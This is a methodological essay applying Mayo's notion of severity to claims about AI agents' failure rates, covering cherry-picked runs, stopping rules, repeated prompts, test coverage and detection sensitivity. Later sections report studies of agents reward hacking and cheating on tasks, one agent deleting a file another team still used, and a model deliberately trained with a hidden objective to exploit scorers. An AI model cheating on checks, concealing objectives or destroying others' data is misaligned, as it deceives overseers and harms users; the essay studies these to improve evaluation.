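The numbers of failures and trials are enough to calculate severity only if nobody picked them for how good or bad they looked. Suppose a company reports that its agent completed 299 tasks in a row without a failure. If it planned 299 tasks and ran only those, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% passes with a severity of 0.95. But if someone found that stretch in a log of 3,000 tasks, it provides almost no evidence for the claim, because an agent that fails in exactly 1% of tasks would produce a clean stretch at least that long in about 80% of such logs.

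*Auditing* (2018), a chapter of Mayo's book, quotes a manual for lawyers that makes the same point with coins. Ten heads in the first ten tosses are evidence that a coin is biased, but a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is likely even if the coin is fair.

### What an audit checks

Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effect" for any way of choosing data, hypotheses or a test criterion that lowers a test's severity or makes it impossible to assess. An audit of the result checks for such effects, and also checks the assumptions of the statistical model and any step from the statistical claim to a larger one. Until a result passes this audit, Mayo speaks only of an "indication" of severity.

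The main example in *Auditing* is a fictional drug company executive, Dr Hack. His trial measured ten outcomes chosen in advance, and the drug showed no significant benefit on any of them. He told his analyst to "shred and dice the data into tiny julienne slices" until something positive turned up. They found a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit, and he reported this to doctors and shareholders without mentioning the search. A useless drug will usually appear to help some subgroup, so his method would probably have produced a positive result whether or not the drug worked.

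Mayo compares this to a Texas marksman who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes. Mayo and Cox note that his high score did not come from the skill the test is supposed to measure, which is hitting a target fixed in advance.

Selection also helps to explain why critics complain that small p-values are too easy to get, while researchers who repeat published experiments under a fixed plan often struggle to get them. Mayo concludes that unreported searching is at fault, not the p-value itself. She doesn't object to exploring data, as long as someone then tests the findings independently or defends them separately.

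### The best of five runs and the worst of twenty claims

Suppose a company runs its agent through five tests of 100 tasks each and reports only the best one, which had no failures. If that were the only test, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% would have a severity of 0.63. But the company would have reported a clean result if any of the five tests had produced one. If the true rate were 1%, all five tests would contain a failure only 0.63^5, or about 10%, of the time, so the severity is 0.10.

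If a clean result from a single run has a severity of s, the same result reported as the best of m independent runs has a severity of s^m. A clean run reported as the best of five would need 457 tasks to reach 0.95, instead of the 299 needed for a single run. It makes more sense to report every run. If the other four runs had five failures between them, the full result is five failures in 500 tasks, and "below 1%" has a severity of 0.38. That is still poor, but it is better than 0.10 because the company is no longer discarding most of its data.

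Someone who wants to refute a promise can make the corresponding mistake. Suppose a critic checks 20 separate promises, all true, and rejects any with a p-value below 0.05. The chance of at least one false refutation can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It is usually lower with failure counts, because they are whole numbers and the chance of rejecting a true promise rarely comes to exactly 5%. If each promise is "at most 0.1%" and each test has 1,000 tasks, a rejection takes at least four failures, which a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% produces 1.9% of the time. Across 20 such tests, the chance of at least one false refutation is about 32%.

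The formula s^m works here too. Four failures in 1,000 tasks normally give "above 0.1%" a severity of 0.98. If the critic picked that result as the worst of 20, the severity is 0.68. Six failures, picked the same way, would still give 0.99. The Bonferroni correction is simpler. It divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so the critic would need a p-value below 0.0025, which here also takes six failures.

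Not every search needs a correction. Mayo and Cox say that when an experiment addresses several distinct questions, each p-value can be interpreted on its own. A correction is needed when the researcher drops most of the questions and keeps the one with the smallest p-value. A company that publishes all 20 results, each with its own severity, has hidden nothing, but a reader who then singles out the worst result must account for that selection.

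Their other example is a search through a DNA database for the source of a sample from a crime scene. If false matches are very rare, each person ruled out makes the eventual match slightly stronger evidence. The crime is known to have happened, and the search is only for who did it. The same reasoning applies to engineers who know that a file has vanished and check 20 components to find the one that deleted it, provided their check seldom identifies the wrong component.

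Selection is harder to correct for when nobody expected the pattern. If a tester notices that the agent failed in three of the twelve tasks with accented file names, no formula can correct for the selection, because nobody can list all the patterns the tester might have noticed. Mayo and Cox say that in laboratory sciences an independent repetition would be virtually obligatory. Here it would take little work, since the tester only has to write new tasks with accented file names.

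### How a stopping rule changes the severity

Suppose an agent fails for the first time on task 100, and testing ends there. The record is the same whether the tester planned to run exactly 100 tasks or to stop at the first failure.

| | Plan: 100 tasks | Plan: stop at first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of "above 0.1%" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Severity of "below 5%" | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Lowest upper limit with severity 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.0% |

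For the claim "above 0.1%", the results that agree less well are those with less sign of failure. That means no failures under the plan of 100 tasks, or a first failure after task 100 under the other plan. In both cases the first 100 tasks run without a failure, which has a probability of 0.999^100, or about 0.90, at a rate of 0.1%.

Results agree less well with "below 5%" when they show more sign of failure. Under the plan of 100 tasks, the tester looks only at the total, so only two or more failures count as worse, and a single failure is a tie even if it comes on task 3. Under the plan to stop at the first failure, a failure on task 3 is much worse than one on task 100. A run with one early failure and no others therefore counts as worse only under the second plan. At a rate of 5%, such a run has a probability of 0.031, which is the difference between 0.963 and 0.994.

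People who accept the likelihood principle deny that the plan affects the evidence. Under the severity approach, a tester who never recorded the plan should report the lower figure.

Other stopping rules do more damage. In a well-known example that Mayo discusses, a researcher tests whether a mean is zero and keeps taking measurements until the average is at least two standard errors from zero. This is certain to happen eventually, even if the true mean is zero. Failure counts behave similarly. Suppose an agent's true rate is exactly the promised 0.1%, and a critic recalculates the p-value after each failure and plans to stop once it drops below 0.05. The chance of a false refutation is about 5% at the first failure, 9% by the second and 14% by the fifth, and it keeps rising as long as the critic continues.

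A company can also stop selectively in its own favor. The claim "at most 0.1%" needs 2,995 tasks with no failures for a severity of 0.95, or 4,742 tasks with one failure. Suppose the company plans the shorter test, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,742 tasks without another. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% now has two chances to pass. It would pass the shorter test 5.0% of the time and the extended one another 2.6% of the time, so the severity is 0.92 instead of 0.95.

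The company can allow the agent a second chance if it plans for one in advance. For example, it could accept the agent if there are no failures in 3,400 tasks, or if there is one failure in those tasks and none in the next 1,916. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass this test only 5% of the time. Some reformers in psychology require researchers to fix their stopping rule before collecting data and to report it. Mayo would accept a report of how the stopping plan changes the error probability, which is a short calculation for this company.

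*Early stopping of Rcts*, an article on randomized controlled trials, objects that error statistics doesn't tell researchers how to control error rates in advance when they look at the data several times. That seems too strong. Mayo cites work on the problem going back to Abraham Wald in 1947, and the two-stage plan above is a small example of such control. The article also argues that severity offers limited guidance when early results look bad, because the trend may reverse. This criticism is fair because severity measures how well the data so far have tested a claim and doesn't predict the rest of the trial.

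### Yanofsky's objection

Corey Yanofsky raises a more fundamental objection in *Many perspectives*, that severity may never converge to the true value in some tests with interim looks. The difficulty is in ranking results by how well they agree with a claim. One can rank them by the number of failures when every test has the same length, but if a test may stop early, it isn't obvious whether two failures in 100 tasks are stronger or weaker evidence of a high rate than 30 in 2,000.

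Yanofsky uses stagewise ordering, the ranking that he says the literature prefers. The SAS software documentation page *Available Sample Space Orderings in a Sequential Test* says that this ordering depends on when the test stopped and on the result at that point, but not on how much data later stages would have added. If a test stops early because of a high result, that result ranks above any result the test could have reached at a later stage.

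Stagewise ordering can keep severity from converging in a failure-rate test. Suppose the promised rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 1%. The tester will stop and reject the promise if there are two or more failures in the first 100 tasks, and will otherwise continue to a million tasks. The test continues about 74% of the time. If it then ends with 10,000 failures, that is overwhelming evidence that the rate is above 0.9%, but the severity of "above 0.9%" is only 0.77. This is because stagewise ordering ranks every early stop as stronger evidence of a high rate than any second-stage result. An agent with a rate of 0.9% would stop early 23% of the time, so the severity would not rise above 0.77 even with a billion tasks in the second stage.

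One reply is that this ranking misapplies condition S-2, which concerns agreement with the particular claim. Two failures in 100 tasks are about 1.2 standard errors above what a rate of 0.9% predicts, while 10,000 in a million are more than ten above. If the tester ranks results by this distance, separately for each claim, the severity of "above 0.9%" is practically 1. With a fixed number of looks, the severity of any true claim of this kind also approaches 1 as the final stage grows, unless the true rate lies exactly on the claim's boundary.

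Under this reply, each claim has its own ranking, so severity may not fall steadily as the claims get stronger. Yanofsky also reports the same failure with the other rankings he found in the literature. His objection therefore shows a gap in Mayo's account, because "agrees less well" needs a further definition whenever a test can stop at different points. A company that wants to look at its results early should state its ranking in the test plan. It can avoid the problem by following up with a new test of fixed length.

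### Does a plan filed in advance help?

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting data. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that it lets others judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, accepts this when the plan is precise and researchers treat it as fixed. If someone files a plan for three tests at the 5% level and reports only the significant one, readers can see from the plan that the minimum severity is 0.86, not 0.95.

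Part of Rubin's argument concerns Popper, for whom severity depended on how the hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge are related, not on how a researcher selected them. This is a reason to distinguish Popper's notion of severity from Mayo's, but it is not an objection to Mayo's.

Rubin's other argument does apply to Mayo. Researchers usually allow themselves to change a plan if a surprise makes the planned analysis unsuitable. Rubin cites research from five fields in which around three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans. Error probabilities describe how a procedure would perform over many repetitions, and other repetitions would bring different surprises and changes. Nobody knows how many there would be, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Rubin thinks this holds even if the actual study had no surprises, as long as the researchers would have changed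 the plan in response to one.

According to Rubin, Lakens answers that other researchers can check whether the conclusion still holds under other defensible analyses. Rubin replies that this ignores the analyses that different data would have prompted. He is right that the exact error rate remains unknown, but a tester can often put a limit on it, especially when counting failures. When the claim is that the failure rate is low, the company could adopt a rule that any disputed task counts as a failure. Whatever surprises arise, this rule cannot make a bad agent more likely to pass. If the agent fails once in 4,742 tasks and a server crash spoils another task, the company counts two failures. The severity of "at most 0.1%" then drops from 0.95 to 0.85, which is the lowest it can be however the crash is interpreted.

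Rubin also accepts that fixed plans suit industrial quality control, where testers know their procedures well. Testing an agent on a defined set of office tasks is more like quality control than like most psychology experiments, although a new AI system may be less predictable than a production line.

### Repeated runs, dropped prompts and patches

AI developers have many opportunities to select favorable results. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a developer who dislikes one run of a test can easily run it again. Choosing among versions of a model has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, tests each on its own 300 prompts and releases one that has no failures. If all ten have a failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have no failures. The released version needs a fresh test, because the developer used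 the earlier one to select it.

Dropping prompts after review can be just as misleading. A developer may have good reason to remove faulty prompts, but reviewers may look for faults only in the prompts the model failed. Suppose a model fails on four of 520 prompts, and reviewers discard all four as ambiguous. With no failures in the remaining 516 prompts, the claim "below 1%" has a severity of 0.994, but this falls to only 0.59 when the four failures are restored. A developer can report both figures, or ask reviewers to judge every prompt without seeing how the model responded.

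The most serious case is patching a system to fix its failures on a test and then rerunning the same test. Suppose the company's agent fails seven of 2,000 tasks, and engineers fix those seven cases and run the same 2,000 tasks again. A run with no failures would normally give the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.15% a severity of 0.95. But the agent had already passed the other 1,993 tasks, so a patch that only recognized the seven failed tasks would be enough to produce a clean result. The agent could pass with almost any failure rate on new tasks, so the second run hardly tests that rate. It is still a good test of the narrower claim that the patch fixed the seven cases without breaking the others.

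Using new tasks solves this problem, but repeated testing still makes a false pass more likely. If the company patches the agent and runs 2,995 new tasks each time, an agent whose failure rate stays at 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing in each round and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. A company that keeps going until it gets a pass will therefore sometimes release an agent that never improved. The company might object that each patch creates a new system that deserves its own test, which is reasonable if the patches work, but it is running the test to find out whether they work.

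One solution is to make each round harder to pass. The company could allow an agent with a rate of 0.1% a 2.5% chance of passing in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous round's chance in each later round. The agent's total chance of passing can then never exceed 5%, however many rounds there are. The first round would need 3,688 clean tasks, the second 4,380, and each later round about 693 more than the one before.

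### What an outsider needs to see

None of these effects is visible in the final numbers of failures and trials. To assess the severity, an outside auditor needs:

- the dated plan, including the claim, the definition of a failure, the number of trials or stopping rule, and any planned looks at the data;
- a log of every run that anyone started, including abandoned ones, with the settings and the version of the system;
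- every prompt or task in the original test, with its result, and a reason and date for each one that someone dropped or rescored;
- a list of the other claims that the testers checked on the same system;
- a history of changes to the system, showing which test items the engineers had seen before each change.

The log of runs matters even when the reported result looks excellent. If 299 clean tasks were the company's only attempt, "below 1%" has a severity of 0.95. If they were the best of five attempts, the severity is 0.77. If nobody knows how many attempts there were, the severity can't be calculated. Rubin quotes Mayo as saying that severity in such cases is "low because we don't have a clue how to compute it!" The auditor's best option is then to ask for a new test and to keep the log.

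## Checking what the trials represent and whether they are independent

Even when a log shows that nobody cherry-picked the results, the severity figures are correct only if the trials fit the assumptions of the binomial model and come from the population the claim is about. Otherwise, the actual severity can be far lower than the formula gives.

### Testing the assumptions

Mayo and Spanos hold that the model's assumptions need their own tests. In an ordinary test of a failure rate, the tester assumes the model is correct and checks which rates fit the data. To test the model itself, the tester takes as the test hypothesis that the trials are independent and follow one distribution, and the alternative includes every way that could be false. If a search that would probably have found a serious violation finds none, the tester can use the model to calculate severity.

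If the statistical model fails the check, the tester can infer only that something is wrong with it. Mayo and Spanos warn against jumping to a particular replacement, such as a model in which each outcome depends on the one before. Suppose the company's agent fails on seven of 2,000 tasks, all within a stretch of 60. If the trials were independent, the chance of a cluster this tight would be less than one in 100 million. An engineer might conclude that each failure makes the next more likely, perhaps because the agent leaves the folders in a mess. But a batch of unusual tasks from one department, or a faulty update during that stretch, could produce the same cluster. The tester could rerun the tasks in random order, restoring the folders after each one, and see which failures recur.

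One contributor to *Many perspectives* points out that tests of assumptions must themselves be severe, or the data may pass them despite a harmful violation. For failure counts, the check is weakest when the trials produce no failures, because there is then no pattern to show whether failures would cluster. The case for independence then rests entirely on how the tester chose and ran the trials.

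*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) also points out that error probabilities usually treat the model as fixed, even if the tester chose it after looking at the data. This complicates Mayo's argument that assumptions do not threaten the objectivity of error statistics because people can test them. If a tester uses the binomial model only when a check finds no clustering, the error rate of the two steps together may differ from the binomial one. A calculation that holds whether or not failures cluster is safer.

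### Thirty prompts, 3,000 runs

Suppose a tester gives a language model 30 prompts, runs each one 100 times and sees no failures. If these were 3,000 independent trials, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% would pass with a severity of almost 1. But suppose the model always fails in 1% of situations and never fails in the rest. Its failure rate is then 1%, and the probability that none of the 30 prompts presents a situation where it fails is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. The severity of "below 1%" is therefore only about 0.26, the same as if the tester had run each prompt once.

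Failures may be less concentrated than this. Let q be the chance of failure in one situation, which varies between situations and has an average of p. If the tester draws m situations at random and runs each one r times, with the runs of a given situation independent of each other, then

Pr(clean test) = (average of (1 − q)^r)^m.

If the failure rate is p, a clean test is least likely when every situation has the same chance of failure, and most likely when each situation either always fails or never does. After a clean test of m situations with r runs each, the severity of "below p" is therefore between 1 − (1 − p)^m and 1 − (1 − p)^(m × r). The minimum holds even if repeated runs of the same prompt affect one another.

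The next table gives the severity of "below 1%" after 3,000 runs without a failure.

| How a 1% failure rate might arise | 30 situations, 100 runs each | 300 situations, 10 runs each | 3,000 situations, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run fails in 1% of situations | 0.26 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| Half of runs fail in 2% of situations | 0.45 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| A tenth of runs fail in 10% of situations | 0.96 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
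| 1% of runs fail in every situation | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

If each run uses a new situation, the binomial formula is exact no matter how the failures are spread across situations, because each run is a separate draw from the population.

Repeats can also exaggerate the evidence that a failure rate is high. Suppose one of the 30 prompts fails on all 100 runs and the others never fail. If all 3,000 runs were independent, 100 failures would be overwhelming evidence of a rate above 1%. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have at least one failing prompt among 30 about 26% of the time. The claim "above 1%" therefore passes with a severity of only 0.74, while "above 0.1%" passes with 0.97.

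### What studies of repeated prompts found

Language model failures seem to concentrate in a minority of prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark of safety risks. With three runs per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. A small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

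*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compares three runs with a hundred runs on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three runs, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With a hundred runs, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, respectively.

The extra runs alone cannot explain this gap, because running the same prompts more often makes an average more precise but doesn't raise it. If Gemma's score were a simple average over its 270 runs, with half a point for a partial failure, there could be at most 12 failures, but a rate of 19.5% predicts about 53. The score and the rate must differ in some other way, and Broadwater acknowledges that they are not directly equivalent.

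Extra runs reveal prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will get through three runs without a failure 86% of the time, but through a hundred runs only 0.6% of the time. The lowest upper limit on a prompt's failure rate with a severity of 0.95 is 63% after three clean runs and 3% after a hundred. As expected, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with a hundred runs for all four models. But 9,000 runs on 90 prompts are still a small sample of situations. If they had all been clean, the guaranteed severity of the claim "below 1%" would have been 0.60. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that correlated responses would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

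In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters a response). Another model labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses, although some of this variation came from inconsistent labeling. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By this measure, 89% of 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of 15 about self-harm were.

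For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.5% of requests, three responses for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three runs per prompt. But the majority label is the wrong standard for a claim about a failure rate. If a model refuses a request 14 times and complies six times, the majority label is "refusal", even though the model failed in 30% of the runs.

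Whether to repeat prompts depends on the claim. If the claim is about the average failure rate across many situations, a tester with a fixed number of runs learns more from new prompts than from repeats. Repeats show how often a particular prompt fails, which matters if users can keep trying. Larsen calculates that, for requests a model complied with at least once, a user would typically need only about two attempts to get it to comply.

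### When agents see each other's work

Results on different tasks can also depend on one another if agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In another experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although agents like these rarely cheated when working alone.

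A network like this does not provide 256 independent trials. A tester who wants to know how often agents in teams cheat should count each separate team as one trial. The tester can learn very little about teams from a low rate of cheating among agents working alone.

### From test tasks to real use

Independent trials can still come from the wrong population. Suppose the company's agent completes 2,995 separate tasks without a failure, but all of them are in private folders, and a fifth of the office's work involves shared folders. An agent that ruined a file in every shared folder would also have passed. The trials severely test the claim that the agent fails on at most 0.1% of tasks in private folders, but they don't test its failure rate in shared folders.

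If the test represents a share c of real use and supports a limit u on the failure rate there, the rate across all use could be as high as c × u + (1 − c). If u is 0.1% and the test covers 99% of use, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1%, nearly all of it from the untested 1%. Even if the test covers all real use, the limit applies to that use only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

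Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate the steps that lead from a benchmark score to a broad claim:

- **Generalization** goes from the test items to new items of the same kind. It is sound if the items are a large enough set of independent draws from one distribution, and the model did not train on them.
- **Extrapolation** goes to other data sets and other ways of scoring. It needs evidence that performance holds up there.
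- **Conceptualization** goes to the task as a whole, such as classifying images. It needs an argument that the items and the scoring capture what the task involves.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Other researchers built a new version of its test set by following the original method, and models performed about 11% to 14% worse on it. They attributed this to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were produced. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better for comparing models' accuracy than for measuring how accurate each one is. A promise of "at most 0.1%" is about an absolute rate, so it is less likely than a ranking to hold on new data.

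They also call the assumption of independent draws from one distribution "not directly testable", which seems to contradict Mayo and Spanos. Both are partly right, because test results can reveal particular violations, such as a cluster of failures, but cannot show that the test tasks resemble those staff will give the agent. Checking that resemblance requires examining how the testers chose the tasks.

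### Which population does a cheating rate describe?

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its public tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

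A gap that large is strong evidence that the two models behave differently on these scenarios. It is weaker evidence about similar scenarios that Gray Swan might have written, because 25 scenarios is a small sample. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even if the scenarios were a random sample and an agent never cheated, the lowest upper limit we could put on its cheating rate with a guaranteed severity of 0.95 would be about 11%.

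The rates are even weaker evidence about everyday use, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from real work. How often an agent cheats at work depends on how often its tasks offer an opportunity. If one office task in a hundred resembled these scenarios and the agents never cheated on the rest, rates of 62.8% and 0.8% would become about 0.6% and 0.008% of all tasks. If one task in ten did, both figures would be ten times higher. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for a buyer to compare the scenarios with its own work.

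The instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt did not forbid it. Strict instructions not to cheat cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of these instructions. Two earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts on a related benchmark. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states the tasks, the instructions and what the rate is a share of.

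*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a wider conclusion that extrapolates from low-stakes tests to settings with higher stakes. There is some support for this. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to worry about high-stakes work, but a low rate does not put an upper limit on failures there. A model's cheating rate also does not predict how it will do on other safety tests. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's, yet were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

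User complaints cannot supply the missing rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, of which 6.0% involve reward hacking. That percentage is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses the reports came from. The reports are more useful for finding kinds of situations that a test has left out.

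### Choosing and reporting the trials

The company should test the agent on new situations before repeating any. Ideally, it would draw tasks at random from a log of what staff ask the agent to do. If it has to write the tasks itself and produces 3,000 variations on 30 templates, it should count them as 30 situations.

The report should give both the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt. Readers who see only "no failures in 3,000 runs" may assume 3,000 independent trials. They can work out that the severity of "below 1%" may be as low as 0.26 if the report gives the result as "no failures in 100 runs of each of 30 prompts". If there are failures, the report should also give the number of prompts they came from.

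The company should stratify, or sample and report each kind of work separately, where the failure rate probably differs between kinds. Suppose the agent completes 2,995 tasks in private folders and 299 in shared ones without a failure. The claim "below 0.1%" then passes for private folders and "below 1%" for shared ones, each with a severity of 0.95. In an office where 20% of tasks involve shared folders, the overall limit is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.28%. The claim that the overall rate is below 0.28% also has a severity of at least 0.95, because the rate could reach 0.28% only if at least one of the two separate limits were false. An office with 2% of its tasks in shared folders can use the same results to get an overall limit of about 0.12%.

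Separate figures also prevent misleading comparisons. Suppose an old agent failed on 10 of 500 tasks in shared folders and 1 of 500 in private ones, while a new agent fails on 3 of 100 and 3 of 900. The new agent has fewer failures per 1,000 tasks, 6 compared with 11, but a higher failure rate in both kinds of folder. It looks better only because its test contained fewer shared-folder tasks, which both agents fail more often. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) traces many reversals of this kind to statistical models whose assumptions do not fit the data. Here the mistake is treating each agent's 1,000 tasks as draws from the same population.

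## Checking whether the test could have seen the failure

Even independent trials from the right population give a misleading failure rate if failures go unrecorded. Suppose the company looks for lost files by comparing the list of file names before and after each task. This reveals a deleted file. But if the agent replaces a contract with an empty document of the same name, the lists match and the task counts as a success. Detection sensitivity, s, is the probability that a test records a failure when one occurs. The severity calculations so far have assumed that s is 1.

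### What missed failures do to severity

A trial adds to the recorded count only if it fails and the test notices, which has probability p × s. Putting p1 × s in place of p1 in the formula for a clean test gives

SEV(p < p1) = 1 − (1 − p1 × s)^n.

| Detection sensitivity | Severity of "below 1%" after 300 clean trials | Lowest upper limit with severity 0.95 after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for "below 1%" at 0.95 |
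|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.2% | 373 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.0% | 598 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 5.0% | 1,497 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 20% | 5,990 |
| 0 | 0 | none | no number is enough |

If the test detects one failure in five, a system that fails in 1% of trials will more often than not complete 300 trials with no recorded failures. Running five times as many trials makes up for this. If the test's sensitivity is zero, no number of trials is enough, because even a system that failed every time would have no recorded failures.

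Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a real case in which the chance of detecting the failure was close to zero. From 1999, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system produced discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors examined the accounts but assumed the system's output was correct, so more audits of the same kind would not have helped. Bajaj distinguishes failures that a known but missing check would catch from failures that no check on the available signals could catch. The overwritten contract is in the first group, because the company could catch it by comparing the contents of files as well as their names.

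In Bajaj's collection, 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The collection includes only failures that someone eventually noticed, so we can't conclude from it that s is 0.47 for AI systems in general.

Kaur describes raising detection sensitivity (s) as the only way to make a very rare harm detectable with a benchmark of limited size. Raising s from 0.2 to 1 helps as much as running five times as many trials, but sensitivity can't improve beyond that.

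A check's average sensitivity can also hide a type of failure that the check never catches. Suppose the company's check catches every deletion but no overwriting, and half of the old agent's failures were deletions. The average is 0.5, but the new agent might fail only by overwriting files, and the check would then miss every failure. Condition S-2 covers every way a claim could be false, including this one. After 300 clean trials, the claim "fewer than 1% of tasks delete a file" therefore still has a severity of 0.95, but "fewer than 1% of tasks delete or overwrite a file" has a severity of zero.

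Missed failures do much less harm to a refutation. The company's earlier test recorded seven failures in 2,000 tasks, which gave the claim that the rate is above 0.1% a severity of 0.995. If that test missed some failures, the evidence against the promise is even stronger. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the same seven failures would support "above 0.32%" as well as they support "above 0.16%" with a sensitivity of 1.

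False alarms threaten a refutation. If the test wrongly records a failure in one sound task in 1,000, the severity of the claim that the failure rate is above 0.1% drops from 0.995 to 0.89. The company can rule out false alarms by inspecting the seven tasks recorded as failures, whereas looking for missed failures means inspecting the other 1,993.

### Estimating detection sensitivity

One way to measure s is to plant known faults in a system and count how many the test finds. An engineer at the company could damage a file in each of 20 tasks and mix these in with the rest, without telling the people or programs that score the results. If the test records all 20, the claim that s is above 0.86 passes with a severity of 0.95. If it records 17, the estimate of s is 0.85, but the data support only the claim that s is above 0.65 at that severity.

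The company can allow for this uncertainty without settling on a value of s. Suppose it decides in advance to accept the agent only if the test records all 20 planted faults and no other failure in 2,995 ordinary tasks. It would then accept an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% with probability

s^20 × (1 − 0.001 × s)^2,995.

This comes to 0.05 if s is 1 and about 0.001 if s is 0.8. A less sensitive test is more likely to miss real failures, but the chance that it misses a planted one, which would reveal the low sensitivity, increases by more. So the probability never exceeds 0.05, and the claim "at most 0.1%" keeps its severity of 0.95 whatever s is. This assumes that the planted faults are no easier to find than real ones.

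Many tests of language models also need a grader, either a person or another model, to decide whether a response is harmful. The tester should check the grader on cases that several careful people have already judged. If the grader flags 34 out of 40 known failures, its sensitivity is about 0.85, and the claim that its sensitivity is above 0.72 passes with a severity of 0.95. The sensitivities of different stages multiply. If the logs capture 90% of failures and the grader recognizes 85% of those, the test's overall sensitivity, s, is about 0.77.

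The grader also needs to be tested on known successes, since one that flags everything would find every planted fault. Kaur makes a similar point about attempts to provoke harmful output. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way.

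### What searches for planted faults have found

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scorers that developers use in training. They asked four teams, who did not know what the flaw was, to look for it. Three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. If the four teams count as independent trials, this result supports only the claim that s is above about 0.25, and only for this flaw.

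Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave AI agents the same task in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single investigation found the flaw 13% of the time, and pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. Finding nothing in a single investigation would therefore have been weak evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows why hit rates can vary so much. Zhu and Chang tested a simulated decision-making program rather than a language model. They divided it into 24 components and ran it under three levels of demand, making 72 units. They planted faults by shifting some of the program's actions by one step, then tried to detect the change from summary records of its behavior.

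For 18 of the 72 units, the program did not visit the relevant situations often enough for any comparison, and Zhu and Chang recorded these as untested, not as passes. In the other 54, detection depended on how much of the program's normal activity ran through the altered part. When the fault affected 15% of that activity, they detected it in none of the 54 units. At 30% they detected it in 17, at 50% in 37, at 75% in 52 and at 95% in all 54. A second way of choosing which actions to alter gave similar numbers. The amount of activity affected predicted detection better than the size of the alteration did. A large fault in a rarely used part of a system can therefore go undetected, which matters if that part handles emergencies.

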